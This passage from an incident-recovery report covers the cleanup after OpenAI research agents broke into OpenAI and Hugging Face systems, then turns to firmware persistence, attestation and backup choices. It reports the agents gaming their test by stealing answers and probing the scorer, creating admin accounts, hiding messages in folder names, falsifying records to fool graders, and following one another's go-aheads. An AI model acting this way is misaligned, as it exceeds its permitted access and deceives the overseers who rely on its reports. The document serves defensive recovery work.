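| 311 repositories used for messages | Disabled them | 20 July |
| 22 administrator accounts that the models had created | Removed them | 20 July |
| Files in the outside storage account | Began preserving and removing them | Soon after the alert |
| Machines known to be compromised | Reimaged them | Soon after the alert |
| The cluster, its management environment, a database and storage systems | Began a full rebuild | Soon after the alert |
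| The package server | Blocked access, then removed it from the agents' research environment | From 20 July |
| Weights of the research model family | Locked them down, with one more checkpoint found later | By 23 July, then 29 July |

OpenAI quickly removed the remnants it could identify, which took away the agents' known means of working. It then started replacing everything connected to those remnants, and this full rebuild covered anything the responders had missed. The most thorough measure was removing the package server, which agents had misused before and after the first rebuild. Organisations can remove a service this way only if they don't need it.

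These figures come from OpenAI, which hired outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. The METR and Redwood review did not cover the clean-up or the intrusion of 19 July.

Staff missed one copy in their first search. By 23 July they had reported that every workload using the family of research models was shut down and the weights were locked. On 29 July they found another checkpoint of the same family, which OpenAI describes as "low-traffic", and shut it down. A search that starts from suspicious activity will find the least active copies last, if at all.

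OpenAI had trained the models, owned the storage and could ask the few employees who used them, yet it took six more days to find a checkpoint that was producing at least some traffic. A checkpoint that nobody had loaded would have produced no traffic. A developer could improve its chances of finding them all by keeping a register of every checkpoint, with its location and users, and comparing the register with what is on its disks.

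OpenAI also kept the weights. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began to change the encryption keys. These steps contained the model but did not eradicate it. Keeping a copy lets researchers study why the model behaved as it did and test whether new safeguards would have stopped it, but someone could steal the copy or load it by mistake. The research value might justify that risk after a cheating incident, but the risk would be much harder to justify for an AI that had tried to seize infrastructure.

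### Rebuilding whatever is in doubt

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Three days later, the company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had closed the flaws used for entry, removed the intruder from the affected clusters, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It had also begun replacing other credentials as a precaution.

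Hugging Face's staff then reconstructed the attack in great detail. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's summary, which counts about 17,600 actions in roughly 6,280 groups between 9 and 13 July. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from a machine at another company that the agents had used as their base. Staff could then match what the agents had tried to do with what Hugging Face's own systems had recorded.

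Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), but they still mattered to the clean-up because a failed attempt can leave a file behind. The agents had scattered pieces of code from security exercises across the company's machines. The code was harmless but looked like rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder inside an operating system. Red Sky Alliance reports that the team rebuilt any system it had doubts about. By the end, it had rebuilt around a third of the company's infrastructure from clean images.

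That figure comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which security executives wrote with help from Hugging Face's responders. The alliance, an industry body, recommends the same approach to others. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem, explains why in an article for SANS, a security training organisation. The agents' records contained long monologues and invented details, so investigators could spend days reconstructing steps that never happened. Lee acknowledges that readers should discount his enthusiasm for the report because he helped write it.

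A hypothetical calculation supports the case for rebuilding. Suppose 1,000 machines are in doubt, one in ten holds a remnant, and investigators have a 5% chance of missing each infected machine. They will wrongly clear five infected machines on average, and the chance that they clear at least one is over 99%. Even if they have only a 0.1% chance of missing each one, the chance that they clear at least one is nearly 10%. These figures assume that the misses are independent. If the AI hid in the same way everywhere, the investigators would tend to find all the remnants or none.

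Investigation may not save much labour either. At Maersk's rate, rebuilding all 1,000 machines would take 2,450 person-days. Investigators who checked them first would still have to rebuild the 95 or so they found infected, so checking would save work only if it took less than about 2.2 person-days per machine. Where engineers can rebuild cloud servers with a script, the limit is far lower, and even a skilled investigator will seldom meet it.

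The trade-off is different for machines that are hard to replace. A hospital scanner may depend on an old computer that only the manufacturer can reinstall, and a database may hold the only current copy of its records. Shutting such systems down on suspicion could do more harm than whatever the AI left on them. It makes more sense to isolate them and have investigators focus on them while other staff rebuild the ordinary servers.

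Rebuilding can settle whether a machine is clean, but it leaves open how the intruder got in and what it took, as it did with OpenAI's package server. Hugging Face needed its reconstruction of events to find out which credentials and data the agents had reached. The alliance's advice makes sense for machines that may not be clean, but following it doesn't remove the need to investigate.

Early counts of what an intruder reached are also likely to change. The post-mortem of 27 July mentions three partial datasets of test solutions, while the summary Schneier quoted a week later lists five datasets. The two counts may cover different things. A team that based its clean-up on the first published list should still check its work against later ones.

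### Agents that were not trying to survive

Hugging Face believes that the agents broke in to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' reasoning, conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. On either account, the agents were trying to pass the test, not to keep themselves running. OpenAI's report describes no case in which an agent copied its weights to an outside machine.

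This made them careless and easier to stop. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, before OpenAI knew it was happening. The agents also repeated steps that had already worked, and they often left encryption keys beside the files they had encrypted, which helped Hugging Face read the files. A rogue AI that expected people to hunt for it would have good reason to avoid both mistakes.

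The agents tried to falsify their own records to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues judge that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained successful, small-scale falsifications. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, and neither group had confirmed the other's account. Responders would be safer relying on logs from equipment the AI could not write to, such as a separate network monitor, and checking the AI's own transcripts against them.

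The failures at OpenAI therefore apply to a rogue AI better than the successes do. Agents with no apparent plan to persist were back online two days after a rebuild and left working keys for others to find. An AI that wanted to return would probably do at least as well. Ending the runs worked best, but it was possible only because the agents ran on the computers of a company that could switch them off.

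### Using AI to examine the evidence

People could not have read the log of 17,600 actions quickly enough to guide the clean-up. Hugging Face used AI agents to build a timeline from it, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It estimates that this took hours instead of days. AI had also helped detect the attack by sorting through security alerts and linking related ones.

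Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models over the internet. Their safety filters blocked the requests because the material consisted of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. GLM-5.2 did the analysis and decrypted most of what the agents had encrypted.

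The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) advises organisations to have an open-weight model ready before an incident and to test whether it can analyse malicious code. A company could instead arrange special permission with a commercial provider. Lee argues that this is no substitute for a tested model. He would probably be right in a widespread incident, because permission is useless if the provider is offline or overwhelmed. A local model, however, needs enough powerful computers that the intruder cannot reach.

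Running the model locally also kept the evidence private. Hugging Face did not yet know whose model had attacked it. If it had sent the logs to a commercial provider, it could have given them, and the stolen credentials they contained, to the company whose agents were responsible. If a rogue AI had broken into a provider's systems, it could have used such requests to follow the investigation.

But running a model locally does not make it trustworthy. The responders need to know where the weights came from, and many organisations download open-weight models from Hugging Face itself. The company found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models. A team that had stored a copy of the model and its digital fingerprint beforehand could check that the file had not changed, without relying on the company's finding. The local model should also be unrelated to the rogue AI, because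 a related model might behave the same way.

Even an honest AI helper can make mistakes. Wijk and colleagues had more than 1,000 very long transcripts to examine, so they had to leave much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". Responders can limit the damage from such mistakes by checking a sample of the results by hand and by giving the same records to two unrelated models.

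The evidence might also mislead an AI assistant helping with the investigation. OpenAI found that some agents had written text intended to deceive automatic graders. Agents also followed instructions they read on the message board. One had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but dropped them when another agent posted a go-ahead. An assistant that reads the same messages might be influenced in the same way.

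Responders could reduce this danger by giving the assistant copies of the logs but no credentials or connection to the systems under repair. People would then carry out the deletions. Responders could also trust the assistant more when it flags a server as infected than when it clears one. A false alarm would mean rebuilding one server unnecessarily, but if the assistant misses an infected server, the rogue AI may use it to get back into all the others.

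## Wiping machines and checking their firmware

OpenAI and Hugging Face reimaged or rebuilt suspect servers. Reimaging, which means erasing the disk and installing a known-good image, removes the AI's programs, its notes and any weights stored there. But a server also has firmware, the software in the chips of its main board, drives, network card and other parts. Firmware runs before or beneath the operating system, and reimaging leaves most of it unchanged. An AI with administrator control of a machine may be able to alter the firmware in some of these chips, and that firmware could then infect the new installation the first time the machine starts.

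The cases below involve human intruders and ordinary malware, but a rogue AI skilled at intrusion could use the same hiding places.

### What reimaging erases and what it leaves

How much data a disk wipe removes depends on the method. A quick format deletes little more than the index of files, and the contents stay until something overwrites them. Solid-state drives also have spare storage that the operating system cannot address, so old data can remain there even after engineers overwrite every visible block. Most modern drives have a built-in command that erases the spare storage too, or that destroys the key the drive used to encrypt its contents.

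In an ordinary PC, the boot software, which loads the operating system, is on the disk. Engineers remove it if they erase the whole disk but may miss it if they erase only the part that holds the operating system. Some other devices store it in a chip. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes malware called RayInitiator that intruders wrote into the boot software of Cisco ASA firewalls, which filter traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. RayInitiator survived restarts and firmware upgrades. The NCSC observed it on models without secure boot, which checks the boot software before running it.

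Cisco learned of these intrusions in May 2025 from government agencies that had found hackers targeting US federal networks, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In September, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued emergency directive *ED 25-03*, which gave federal agencies until the end of the next day to copy the memory of every internet-facing ASA device and submit the copies for examination. The intruders had been able to alter the firewalls' supposedly read-only memory since at least 2024, so some changes may have gone unnoticed for months.

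In April 2026 CISA and the NCSC reported another program, FIRESTARTER, on Cisco's Firepower firewalls. CISA had written in 2025 that secure boot on Firepower devices would detect the changes made to the ASA models, but FIRESTARTER persisted in a different way. Help Net Security's *New Cisco firewall malware can only be killed by pulling the plug* explains that the malware saved itself and rewrote the startup instructions whenever an administrator restarted the device normally, but cutting the power gave it no time to do so. CyberScoop reported that CISA found the malware after its network monitoring picked up suspicious connections from one federal agency's firewall.

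The 2025 directive required agencies to disconnect a compromised firewall from the network but leave it switched on, which preserves the contents of its memory. For FIRESTARTER, CISA recommends unplugging the device from all power for at least a minute, and CISA and Cisco also recommend wiping and reimaging it, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. Responders can follow both sets of guidance by copying the memory before unplugging the device.

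FIRESTARTER shows that malware can survive patching, which is much easier than surviving reimaging because an upgrade may leave some of a device's files in place. The Stack reports that COATHANGER, malware for Fortinet's network devices, also survived restarts and firmware upgrades.

The LoJax malware survived both reinstallation and replacement of the hard disk. A group that the security company ESET calls Sednit used it against government organisations in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe. ESET's news site, WeLiveSecurity (2018), explains that the intruders had added a module to the main-board firmware that could put malware back on the disk as the computer started. Removing the module meant rewriting the firmware chip, which few computer owners know how to do. According to ESET's *LoJax* (2018), it was the first malware of this type found in a real attack.

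ESET found LoJax while investigating Sednit and confirmed that it had infected at least one firmware chip. This proves that the method works, but not that it is common. ESET claims that such a change can only be detected by scanning the firmware, though it also sells a scanner that does this.

Many servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart or repair the server remotely. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) calls its version iLO. The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* describes iLO as having its own processor, memory, storage and network card, all independent of the server's operating system. The Iranian company Amnpardaz found malware in these controllers and named it iLOBleed. Intruders had used it since 2020 and wiped the servers of Iranian organisations.

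Reinstalling the server's operating system did not affect iLOBleed, and upgrading the controller's firmware did not remove it. The malware blocked the upgrade while making it look as if it had finished, IT World Canada reported. Amnpardaz published two ways to recognise an infected controller: small differences in its login page, and checksums (short fingerprints of a file) of the altered firmware. The login page check would not work against a more careful intruder who copied the page correctly.

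HPE (2022) states that only iLO 4 was affected and that the company fixed the flaw in 2017, so the victims were presumably running old firmware. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* warns that newer controllers can also be at risk if an intruder can install an older, flawed firmware version. HPE is probably listing only the products that iLOBleed infected, while Eclypsium considers what a similar attacker could do next.

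Attacks on drives and network cards are less well documented. Gligor and Woo (2019), in *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally*, list persistent malware in both and in USB device controllers. They cite only research papers on network cards, while their sources on disk controllers include a 2013 press report about a US National Security Agency catalogue of back doors. Gligor told The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 4.13.19* (2019) that malware had been turning up in such controllers since about 2008. Graphics processors are not on the list, but they deserve attention after a rogue AI incident because large models usually run on them.

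### How much of a model fits in a chip

Firmware chips are too small to hold a large model. Suppose a rogue AI has a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), each stored in four bits. The weights then occupy 10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 bytes, or 500 GB. If a main-board firmware chip holds 32 MB, one copy would need about 15,600 chips, even if they stored nothing else.

| Parameters | Size at four bits each | 32 MB chips needed |
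|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 15,625 |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | 1,094 |
| 8 billion | 4 GB | 125 |
| 1 billion | 500 MB | 16 |
| 60 million | 30 MB | 1 |

Only the smallest of these models fits in a single chip, and it would leave almost no room for the firmware the computer needs to start. If a quarter of the chip were free, a model stored there could have at most 16 million parameters. The smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that could do little more than continue a piece of text, had over 100 million.

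An AI could in theory divide its weights among many machines, as in Gruetzemacher's scenario. With 8 MB free on each main board, a trillion-parameter model would need 62,500 boards, or more if the AI stored spare pieces in case engineers rewrote some of the chips.

The more realistic danger is a small program that fetches a copy from somewhere else. Downloading 500 GB at one gigabit per second takes about 67 minutes, and blocking the download would stop the program. A management controller is a particularly good place for such a program because it has its own network connection and works even when the server's operating system is not running. The controller might also have enough storage for a small model. A controller with 4 GB could just hold the 8-billion-parameter model, if it held nothing else.

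Drives are large enough to hold a full copy of the AI, and their own firmware carries out the command to erase them. A drive with altered firmware could report a complete erase while keeping 500 GB hidden. This attack is hypothetical, but the iLOBleed malware did something similar when it faked the firmware upgrade that would have removed it.

### Attestation, step by step

Engineers can't open every chip on every machine, so they need evidence from the machines about what is running on them. Attestation is a signed report from a device about the software it started with. The usual version uses hashes and a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one bit of the file changes the hash.

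In *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, Perito and Tsudik describe how the record builds up while the machine starts. Later steps send that record to another machine.

1. A small piece of code that nobody can alter runs first. It hashes the main-board firmware and stores the result in the security chip.
2. The firmware starts, hashes the boot software and adds that result to the record. Each stage does the same for the next until the core of the operating system has loaded.
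3. A clean machine, the verifier, sends a random number that it has never used before.
4. The security chip signs the record together with the random number, using a key that never leaves the chip.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, then compares the record with reference values from a machine known to be clean.

The security chip combines each new hash with the previous value, so that new value = hash(old value, hash of the next stage). Software can add to this record but cannot change or remove anything in it without restarting the machine. If intruders had added a LoJax module to the firmware, the first step would have recorded the altered firmware before the module could run. The random number prevents a compromised machine from reusing a report from before its infection.

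In secure boot, the machine itself compares each hash with a value signed by a trusted party and returns to a saved state if one doesn't match. With attestation, the machine starts whatever it finds, and the verifier judges it. A recovery team can use both, because secure boot stops known problems immediately and attestation provides a record for every machine.

### What a clean report can miss

Attestation is only as reliable as the code that runs first. Eclypsium notes that the HPE servers infected by iLOBleed had no hardware root of trust for the controller, so there was no unalterable starting point for checking it. On such equipment, altered firmware could supply a false hash of itself.

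A clean report also covers only what the machine measured. Gligor and Woo point out that attestation usually checks software, not the complete state of a system. Firmware in a drive or network card may be missing from the record, as may ordinary data. A server could pass every check with a copy of the rogue AI's weights in its archive, because the weights don't run during startup and no stage would hash them. Attestation therefore can't replace searching the disks for stored copies.

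A report on how a machine started won't show an infection that happens a minute later. Gligor and Woo describe how an unchecked computer can infect one that has already passed, then restart from clean software before its own check. Both computers pass, but one is infected. Gligor and Woo cite Duqu 2 as real malware that moved between machines in a similar way. Teams can prevent this by separating machines that have passed from those that haven't.

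Passing the check doesn't make the software safe either, because the reference values might match a version with a flaw that the AI knows how to exploit. A mismatch may mean only that someone installed a legitimate update. An organisation with many types of server needs correct values for each type and version, from a source the AI could not have changed.

Gligor and Woo argue that attestation shifts trust to the companies that install its keys and distribute the certificates for checking them. A compromised computer could also forward the verifier's request to the security chip of a clean computer and return that chip's response. To prevent this, the team needs to know which chip belongs to which machine, ideally from a list made before the incident.

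*TrustCheckpoints* (Doku and Dinda, 2025) goes further, claiming that once a device's secrets leak, no cryptographic method can establish whether the device is still infected, because an intruder with all the keys can produce the same messages as a healthy device. This is a serious concern if the rogue AI collected keys, as the agents at OpenAI did. But copying a password from a server is much easier than extracting a key that never leaves a security chip, so attestation is still worthwhile if there is no sign that the AI obtained the chip's key or the manufacturer's.

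### Firmware that can repair itself

Manufacturers can make this work easier by building machines that detect and reverse changes to their own firmware. NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193; Regenscheid, 2018) cover protecting firmware from unauthorised changes, detecting any that occur, and recovering from them quickly and securely.

A device can protect its firmware by refusing any update without a valid signature from its maker. It can detect tampering by checking the firmware before running it, usually by comparing hashes. To recover, it needs a trusted copy that an intruder who has altered the working firmware cannot also alter.

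The firmware company AMI describes three grades of platform. A "Protected" platform can resist unauthorised changes but may not be able to repair itself fully. A "Recoverable" one can detect damage and restore its firmware, and a "Resilient" one meets all the guidelines. A machine earns a grade only if every critical device in it qualifies. AMI's *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience* lists management controllers, storage devices, network controllers and graphics processors among the parts that need protection.

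These guidelines help most when an organisation is buying equipment, because a recovery team cannot add an unalterable starting point to an old server during an emergency. NIST also observes that people may rarely or never update a device's firmware, so even a well-designed machine could be running an old version.

Two attacks remain possible on a machine that meets the guidelines. If the AI has stolen the maker's signing key, it can sign its own firmware and the machine will accept it. Restoring an old trusted copy of the firmware, like using an old installation image, may also bring back a flaw the maker has since fixed. Eclypsium describes a similar downgrade problem. A team should therefore update the firmware immediately after restoring it, before the machine rejoins the network.

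### Starting from a device nobody trusts

In 2010 Perito and Tsudik proposed a way to clean small embedded devices, such as the sensors in water and power networks, without relying on keys or a security chip. Their method fills the device's memory completely to leave no room for malware, rather than trying to find it.

In the simplest version, the verifier sends enough random data to fill all the device's writable memory, and the device sends it back. Because its memory is fixed in size, the device can return all the data only if it has overwritten whatever was there before, including any malware. The verifier can then send new software to the device.

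Returning all the data is slow, so Perito and Tsudik have the device return a short fingerprint instead. An ordinary hash would not be secure, because malware could compute it as the data arrived, without storing the data. They therefore use a keyed fingerprint and send the key as the last part of the random data. The device cannot begin computing the fingerprint until the key arrives, so it has to store everything sent before it. The verifier can also use an encrypted copy of the new software as the random-looking data. Once the device has proved that it stored this copy, the verifier sends the decryption key, which saves a second transfer.

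They tried this on a sensor with 644 KB of memory. Sending the data took about 59 seconds, and computing the fingerprint took between 28 and 95 seconds, depending on the method. To save time, they suggest checking only some blocks of memory. In their example, malware occupies 51 of 5,120 blocks and the device checks 512 at random. Their formula gives a detection probability of about 99.4%, although the paper prints 99.94%. But if a program occupied only one block, the same check would find it less than 10% of the time. Spot checks are therefore unsuitable for finding a small program that could fetch a copy of an AI.

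The proof assumes that the device has a little memory that software cannot change, which holds the code for receiving and returning the data. It also assumes that the intruder has not altered the hardware and that the device has no outside help during the test, since a second computer could store the random data for it. Later protocols time each answer so that a distant helper would be too slow. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* points out that nobody had compared the published methods in the same setting, and that the teams that had tested theirs on real devices had not released their code.

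A recovery team could use the same idea on a suspicious drive by filling it with random data and reading all the data back, which takes about five and a half hours for a 2 TB drive at 200 MB per second. A drive hiding 500 GB would run out of space. However, a 2 TB solid-state drive with 7% spare storage has 140 GB that the test might not reach, which is enough to hide the 70-billion-parameter model in the table above. The test also can't show that the drive's firmware is clean, because the firmware is outside the storage being tested.

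Gligor and Woo aimed for a stronger result, which they call establishing a root of trust. The verifier must be able to conclude that the machine contains exactly the content the verifier chose, and that the chosen code runs next. They also allow for an intruder who has unlimited computing power and can break any encryption.

Their method measures time as well as checking the answer. The verifier sends random numbers that define a calculation over every word of the machine's memory. If the words are v₀ to v_d, the machine must compute

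H(v) = Σ (vᵢ ⊕ sᵢ) × xⁱ mod p

where x is random, p is a large prime number, and "mod p" means taking the remainder after division by p. The machine generates each mask sᵢ from k random numbers sent by the verifier, and ⊕ combines the mask with the memory word bit by bit. The fastest honest program starts at one end of the memory and repeatedly multiplies by x and adds the next word, a method called Horner's rule.

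Gligor and Woo prove, for a detailed model of a real processor, that no other program can match this one in both memory and time. Malware that stays in memory therefore displaces words that the calculation needs, and must either fetch them from elsewhere, which takes extra time, or return a wrong answer. With the prime they tested and ten devices in the machine, the chance that an infected machine passes is below one in 40 million.

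The ten devices have to run the test together. Otherwise, an unchecked network card could rewrite the memory of a device that had already passed, or a fast chip could do some of the calculation for a slow one. Switching the devices on one at a time doesn't solve this, because some cannot be powered separately and malware could act between power-on and the test.

Gligor and Woo's test needs no secrets or special hardware in the machine, but it needs a source of true random numbers and exact specifications of every part. Many manufacturers don't publish specifications in enough detail. The verifier must also connect directly to the machine to measure very small delays, so a team cannot run the test over the internet.

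The measurements were preliminary and covered only the calculation, not a complete check of a working server. With k = 64, one small processor needed close to 700 seconds for 512 MB of memory. A server with 512 GB would need about eight days at that rate. Server processors are faster and could share the work, but coordinating them with all the other chips would be harder.

Doku and Dinda claim to have built the first working version, using a cheap development board and a separate microcontroller to time it. The board went over 192 KB of its fastest memory 500 times so that tiny delays would add up, which took about 10 seconds in total. They report that this reliably detected malware consisting of a single instruction. Their system can extend the check to the board's main memory.

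Doku and Dinda still had to fix the processor's speed, control its temperature, and switch off or trust every part that could write directly to memory. They also needed a clean board of the same type to measure the normal time. A laboratory or manufacturer could arrange this for an important controller, but a hospital with thousands of different machines could not. For now, most recovery teams will have to choose between rewriting firmware and replacing equipment.

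### When to replace the hardware

In 2023 Barracuda Networks, which sells appliances that filter email, advised its customers to throw away appliances it had just patched. It had discovered intruders in some appliances on 19 May and begun releasing fixes the next day. According to Mandiant, a security company that investigated, the intruders quickly changed their malware and added new ways of staying on the appliances. SecurityWeek's *Chinese APT Was Prepared for Remediation Efforts in Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Attack* reports that the intruders had prepared for a clean-up by placing back doors on selected targets.

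On 6 June Barracuda told customers to replace every compromised appliance immediately, regardless of which patches it had. The FBI gave the same advice, according to Tenable's *CVE-2023-2868*. In *CVE-2023-2868* (2023), Rapid7 inferred that the malware might survive a wipe, but did not demonstrate this. Barracuda's security chief told Cybersecurity Dive that the patch had fully fixed the flaw and that the company recommended replacement "out of an abundance of caution". Customers with uncompromised appliances only had to confirm that theirs were up to date.

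The advice was reasonable even if nothing had survived in the firmware. Suppose a new appliance costs $5,000 and another intrusion would cost $1 million. Replacement is worth the money if there is more than a 0.5% chance that the old appliance is still infected after cleaning. For a $300,000 server full of graphics processors and the same potential loss, that chance would have to be above 30%. But a surviving rogue AI could cause losses far beyond one organisation, which would lower both thresholds. A global incident would also leave few spare servers to buy, and that shortage would raise the thresholds.

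Rewriting the firmware is the middle option. Engineers should do it with an external tool that connects directly to the chip, because infected firmware can fake an update, as iLOBleed did. They should first save the old contents as evidence, then write a trusted version and read it back to check it. On servers where the management controller can change the main-board firmware, they should rewrite both the controller's and the main board's firmware with all power disconnected. They should reimage the machine only afterwards, because the old firmware might otherwise infect the new installation.

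Reading back the installed version matters after ordinary updates too. CISA's *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities* reports that several organisations believed they had updated their firewalls but had not reached the minimum safe version. There is little point in cleaning a device if nobody will fix new flaws in it. The 2025 directive told agencies to disconnect some models permanently when Cisco's support for them ended, even if they had found no sign of intrusion.

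Organisations that rent cloud servers can't open them to rewrite the firmware on a chip. They can replace their virtual machines and ask the provider for attestation reports, but the provider has to check and repair the hardware underneath.

The table applies these considerations to a suspected rogue AI. Its choices are judgments based on ordinary malware, and a team should be stricter if it finds any altered firmware.

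| Situation | Choice | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The AI never had administrator control, and attestation matches the reference values | Reimage | The team restores a copy along with the data |
| The AI had administrator control of a PC or server | Rewrite the main-board firmware with an external tool, then reimage | Malware survives in a drive or network card |
| The AI could reach the management controller | Rewrite the controller and main-board firmware externally, or replace the main board | The new firmware has the same flaw |
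| The team doubts that a drive really erases its data | Replace the drive | Someone later reuses the old one |
| The device is a sealed appliance, or its maker no longer supports it | Replace the device | Engineers copy altered settings from the old one |
| The machine contains expensive graphics processors | Ask the maker to rewrite the firmware, and isolate the machine until it passes attestation | The report omits some of the chips |
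| Nobody can replace or reinstall the machine | Isolate it and monitor its connections from separate equipment | The remnant stays inactive and unnoticed |

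## Choosing backups and rebuilding software from trusted sources

Rewriting the firmware and reimaging the disk leave a machine with an operating system but none of the organisation's own programs or data. Backups usually contain both, along with anything the AI had left on the network before the backup. The main rule is therefore to restore data from backups but rebuild programs from sources the AI could not have changed.

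Programs are more dangerous to restore than data because a hidden program can act as soon as a computer runs it, whereas a table of hospital bookings does nothing until a program reads it. Programs are also easier to replace, since a hospital can get another copy of its word processor from the manufacturer, but nobody else has its bookings. For ransomware, the UK's Department for Education similarly advises wiping infected devices, installing software over a clean network, and making sure a device is free from malware before restoring a backup to it.

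Restoring only the records and reinstalling the programs is slower than copying everything back. Many backups contain the entire disk of a virtual machine, so restoring one also restores its programs. Engineers have to open the stored disk on a clean machine and copy out only the records. They also need the installation files for each program. CISA's *#StopRansomware Guide* recommends storing source code or installers with the offline backups, because a saved image may not install correctly on different hardware.

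### Data that can carry instructions

Some data contains instructions that a computer can run. A spreadsheet may contain macros, which are small programs that run when someone opens it. A configuration file may name a program to run at startup, and a database may store commands as well as records. If engineers restore these files as ordinary data, they can bring a remnant of the rogue AI back onto a newly built server.

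AI agents make the problem worse because they may follow instructions in any text they read. The security company Snyk reports that an April 2026 version of the Shai-Hulud worm used an AI coding agent's settings file to stay on developers' computers. A developer who wiped an infected laptop and then restored a project folder could have restored that file too. At OpenAI, agents wrote messages in folder names, so restoring the server's folders would have brought back the messages even if the folders were empty.

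Different kinds of files need different treatment. Engineers can export database records as plain text and load them into a newly installed database, then review the stored commands separately. They can convert documents to a format that cannot hold macros. For configuration files, CISA advises organisations to keep templates offline and to record and audit every change to them. A team could then recreate the settings without trusting the old server. Teams should keep notes that agents wrote for themselves or each other out of the new system, but save a copy as evidence.

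This can disrupt work, since an accounts department may depend on a macro that someone wrote ten years ago and nobody fully understands. A person would have to read the macro before restoring it, or the department would have to work without it for a while.

A backup might also contain the AI's weights. Virus scanners look mainly for malicious programs and would probably miss the weights, but the size of the files might reveal them. If a server's backups grew by 500 GB in one night, a team should find out why. This check would miss an AI that spread its weights over many machines or added them slowly.

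### Offline and unalterable backups

A team can choose among backups only if some survive. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on the company's 2025 investigations, describes ransomware groups that mapped their victims' backup storage and then deleted what they found. A rogue AI could do the same to make recovery harder, or could leave the backups in place and hide a remnant in them.

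An offline backup is on a tape or disk that is disconnected from the network, so no program on the network can change it. The NCSC's *Mitigating malware and ransomware attacks* recommends several copies in different places, none of them permanently connected. Engineers have to connect each copy to update it, and an AI already on the network could reach it then. Connecting only one copy at a time keeps the others out of reach.

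Immutable storage prevents files from being changed or deleted for a set period. It stays connected, so an organisation can add new backups every hour. However, its protection depends on the storage provider's software and administrators, and CISA warns that setting it up wrongly can be expensive. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) also advises companies to separate backup systems from the main user directory. An intruder who takes over the directory then does not automatically control the backups.

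Many organisations rely on a cloud service that copies each change as it happens, so a damaged file soon replaces the good one. The NCSC suggests checking that the service can restore earlier versions of files. Such services often keep old versions only for a limited time. If the limit is 30 days and the AI arrived 60 days ago, every version may date from after its arrival.

None of these methods removes anything the AI left. If a copy of the AI was on a server when the backup ran, the backup would include it, and unalterable storage would prevent the team from deleting it until the retention period ended. The team would have to record which backups contained a copy and limit who could read them.

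Mandiant recommends cleaning and checking restored systems in a separate, isolated environment before putting them into service, partly to avoid what it calls a "reinfection loop". A test restore there could go as follows.

1. Engineers build a few machines from known-good images on a network with no connection to the old one or to the internet.
2. They connect one copy of the backup so that the machines can read it but not write to it.
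3. They scan the backup and copy only the data they need to the new machines.
4. They start the service and use separate equipment to record every connection it attempts.
5. Staff who know the service check that the records are complete and usable.
6. Engineers erase the test machines before the real restoration.

The first three steps follow the NCSC's advice to connect backups only to devices known to be clean, and to scan the backups because malware may have entered them before anyone discovered the attack. The test is better at finding missing or damaged data than at proving that a backup is safe, because a program like the one in Gruetzemacher's scenario would stay inactive until it detected signs that the internet was back. Engineers could set the clocks forward and imitate a few websites to trigger such a program, but a capable AI might have prepared it for that.

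### Calculating a restore point

An older backup is more likely to date from before the AI's arrival, but restoring it loses more recent work. A simple model shows how old is old enough. Suppose half of all intrusions last more than 30 days before discovery, half of those last at least another 30, and so on. A 90-day-old backup then has a chance of ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%, of dating from after the intruder's entry. If m is the median length of an intrusion, a backup made t days before discovery has this chance of postdating entry:

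P = 2^(−t/m)

The 30-day figure is only an example. In its 2025 investigations, Mandiant found a median of 14 days between entry and discovery. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* also gives separate medians for organisations that found the intruder themselves and those that were told by an outsider. Putting these figures into the formula gives the probabilities and ages below.

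| Intrusions in 2025 | Time before discovery | Chance that a 90-day-old backup postdates entry | Age at which the chance falls to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the organisation itself | Median of about 9 days | 0.1% | 39 days |
| All investigated | Median of 14 days | 1.2% | 61 days |
| Reported by an outsider | Median of 25 days | 8% | 108 days |
| Espionage | Median of 122 days | 60% | 527 days |
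| BRICKSTORM, malware that hides on network equipment | Average of 393 days | 80% | 1,177 days |

A 90-day-old backup is probably safe after a typical intrusion but probably unsafe after an espionage case. No one has measured how long rogue AIs go undetected. An AI that wanted to stay hidden would behave more like a spy than a ransomware gang, which has to announce itself to be paid. The 122-day median for espionage cases is therefore the more cautious starting point.

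The 14-day median can also mislead because it combines short and long intrusions. If one intrusion in six followed the espionage curve and the rest had a median of 11 days, the overall median would still be about 14 days, but a 90-day-old backup would have a 10% chance of having been made after the intruder got in, instead of 1.2%.

The formula can also include the cost of lost data. Let c be the cost of losing one day's data and L the cost of restoring a contaminated backup. The expected cost is c × t + L × 2^(−t/m), and it is lowest when

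t = m × log₂(L × ln 2 ÷ (c × m))

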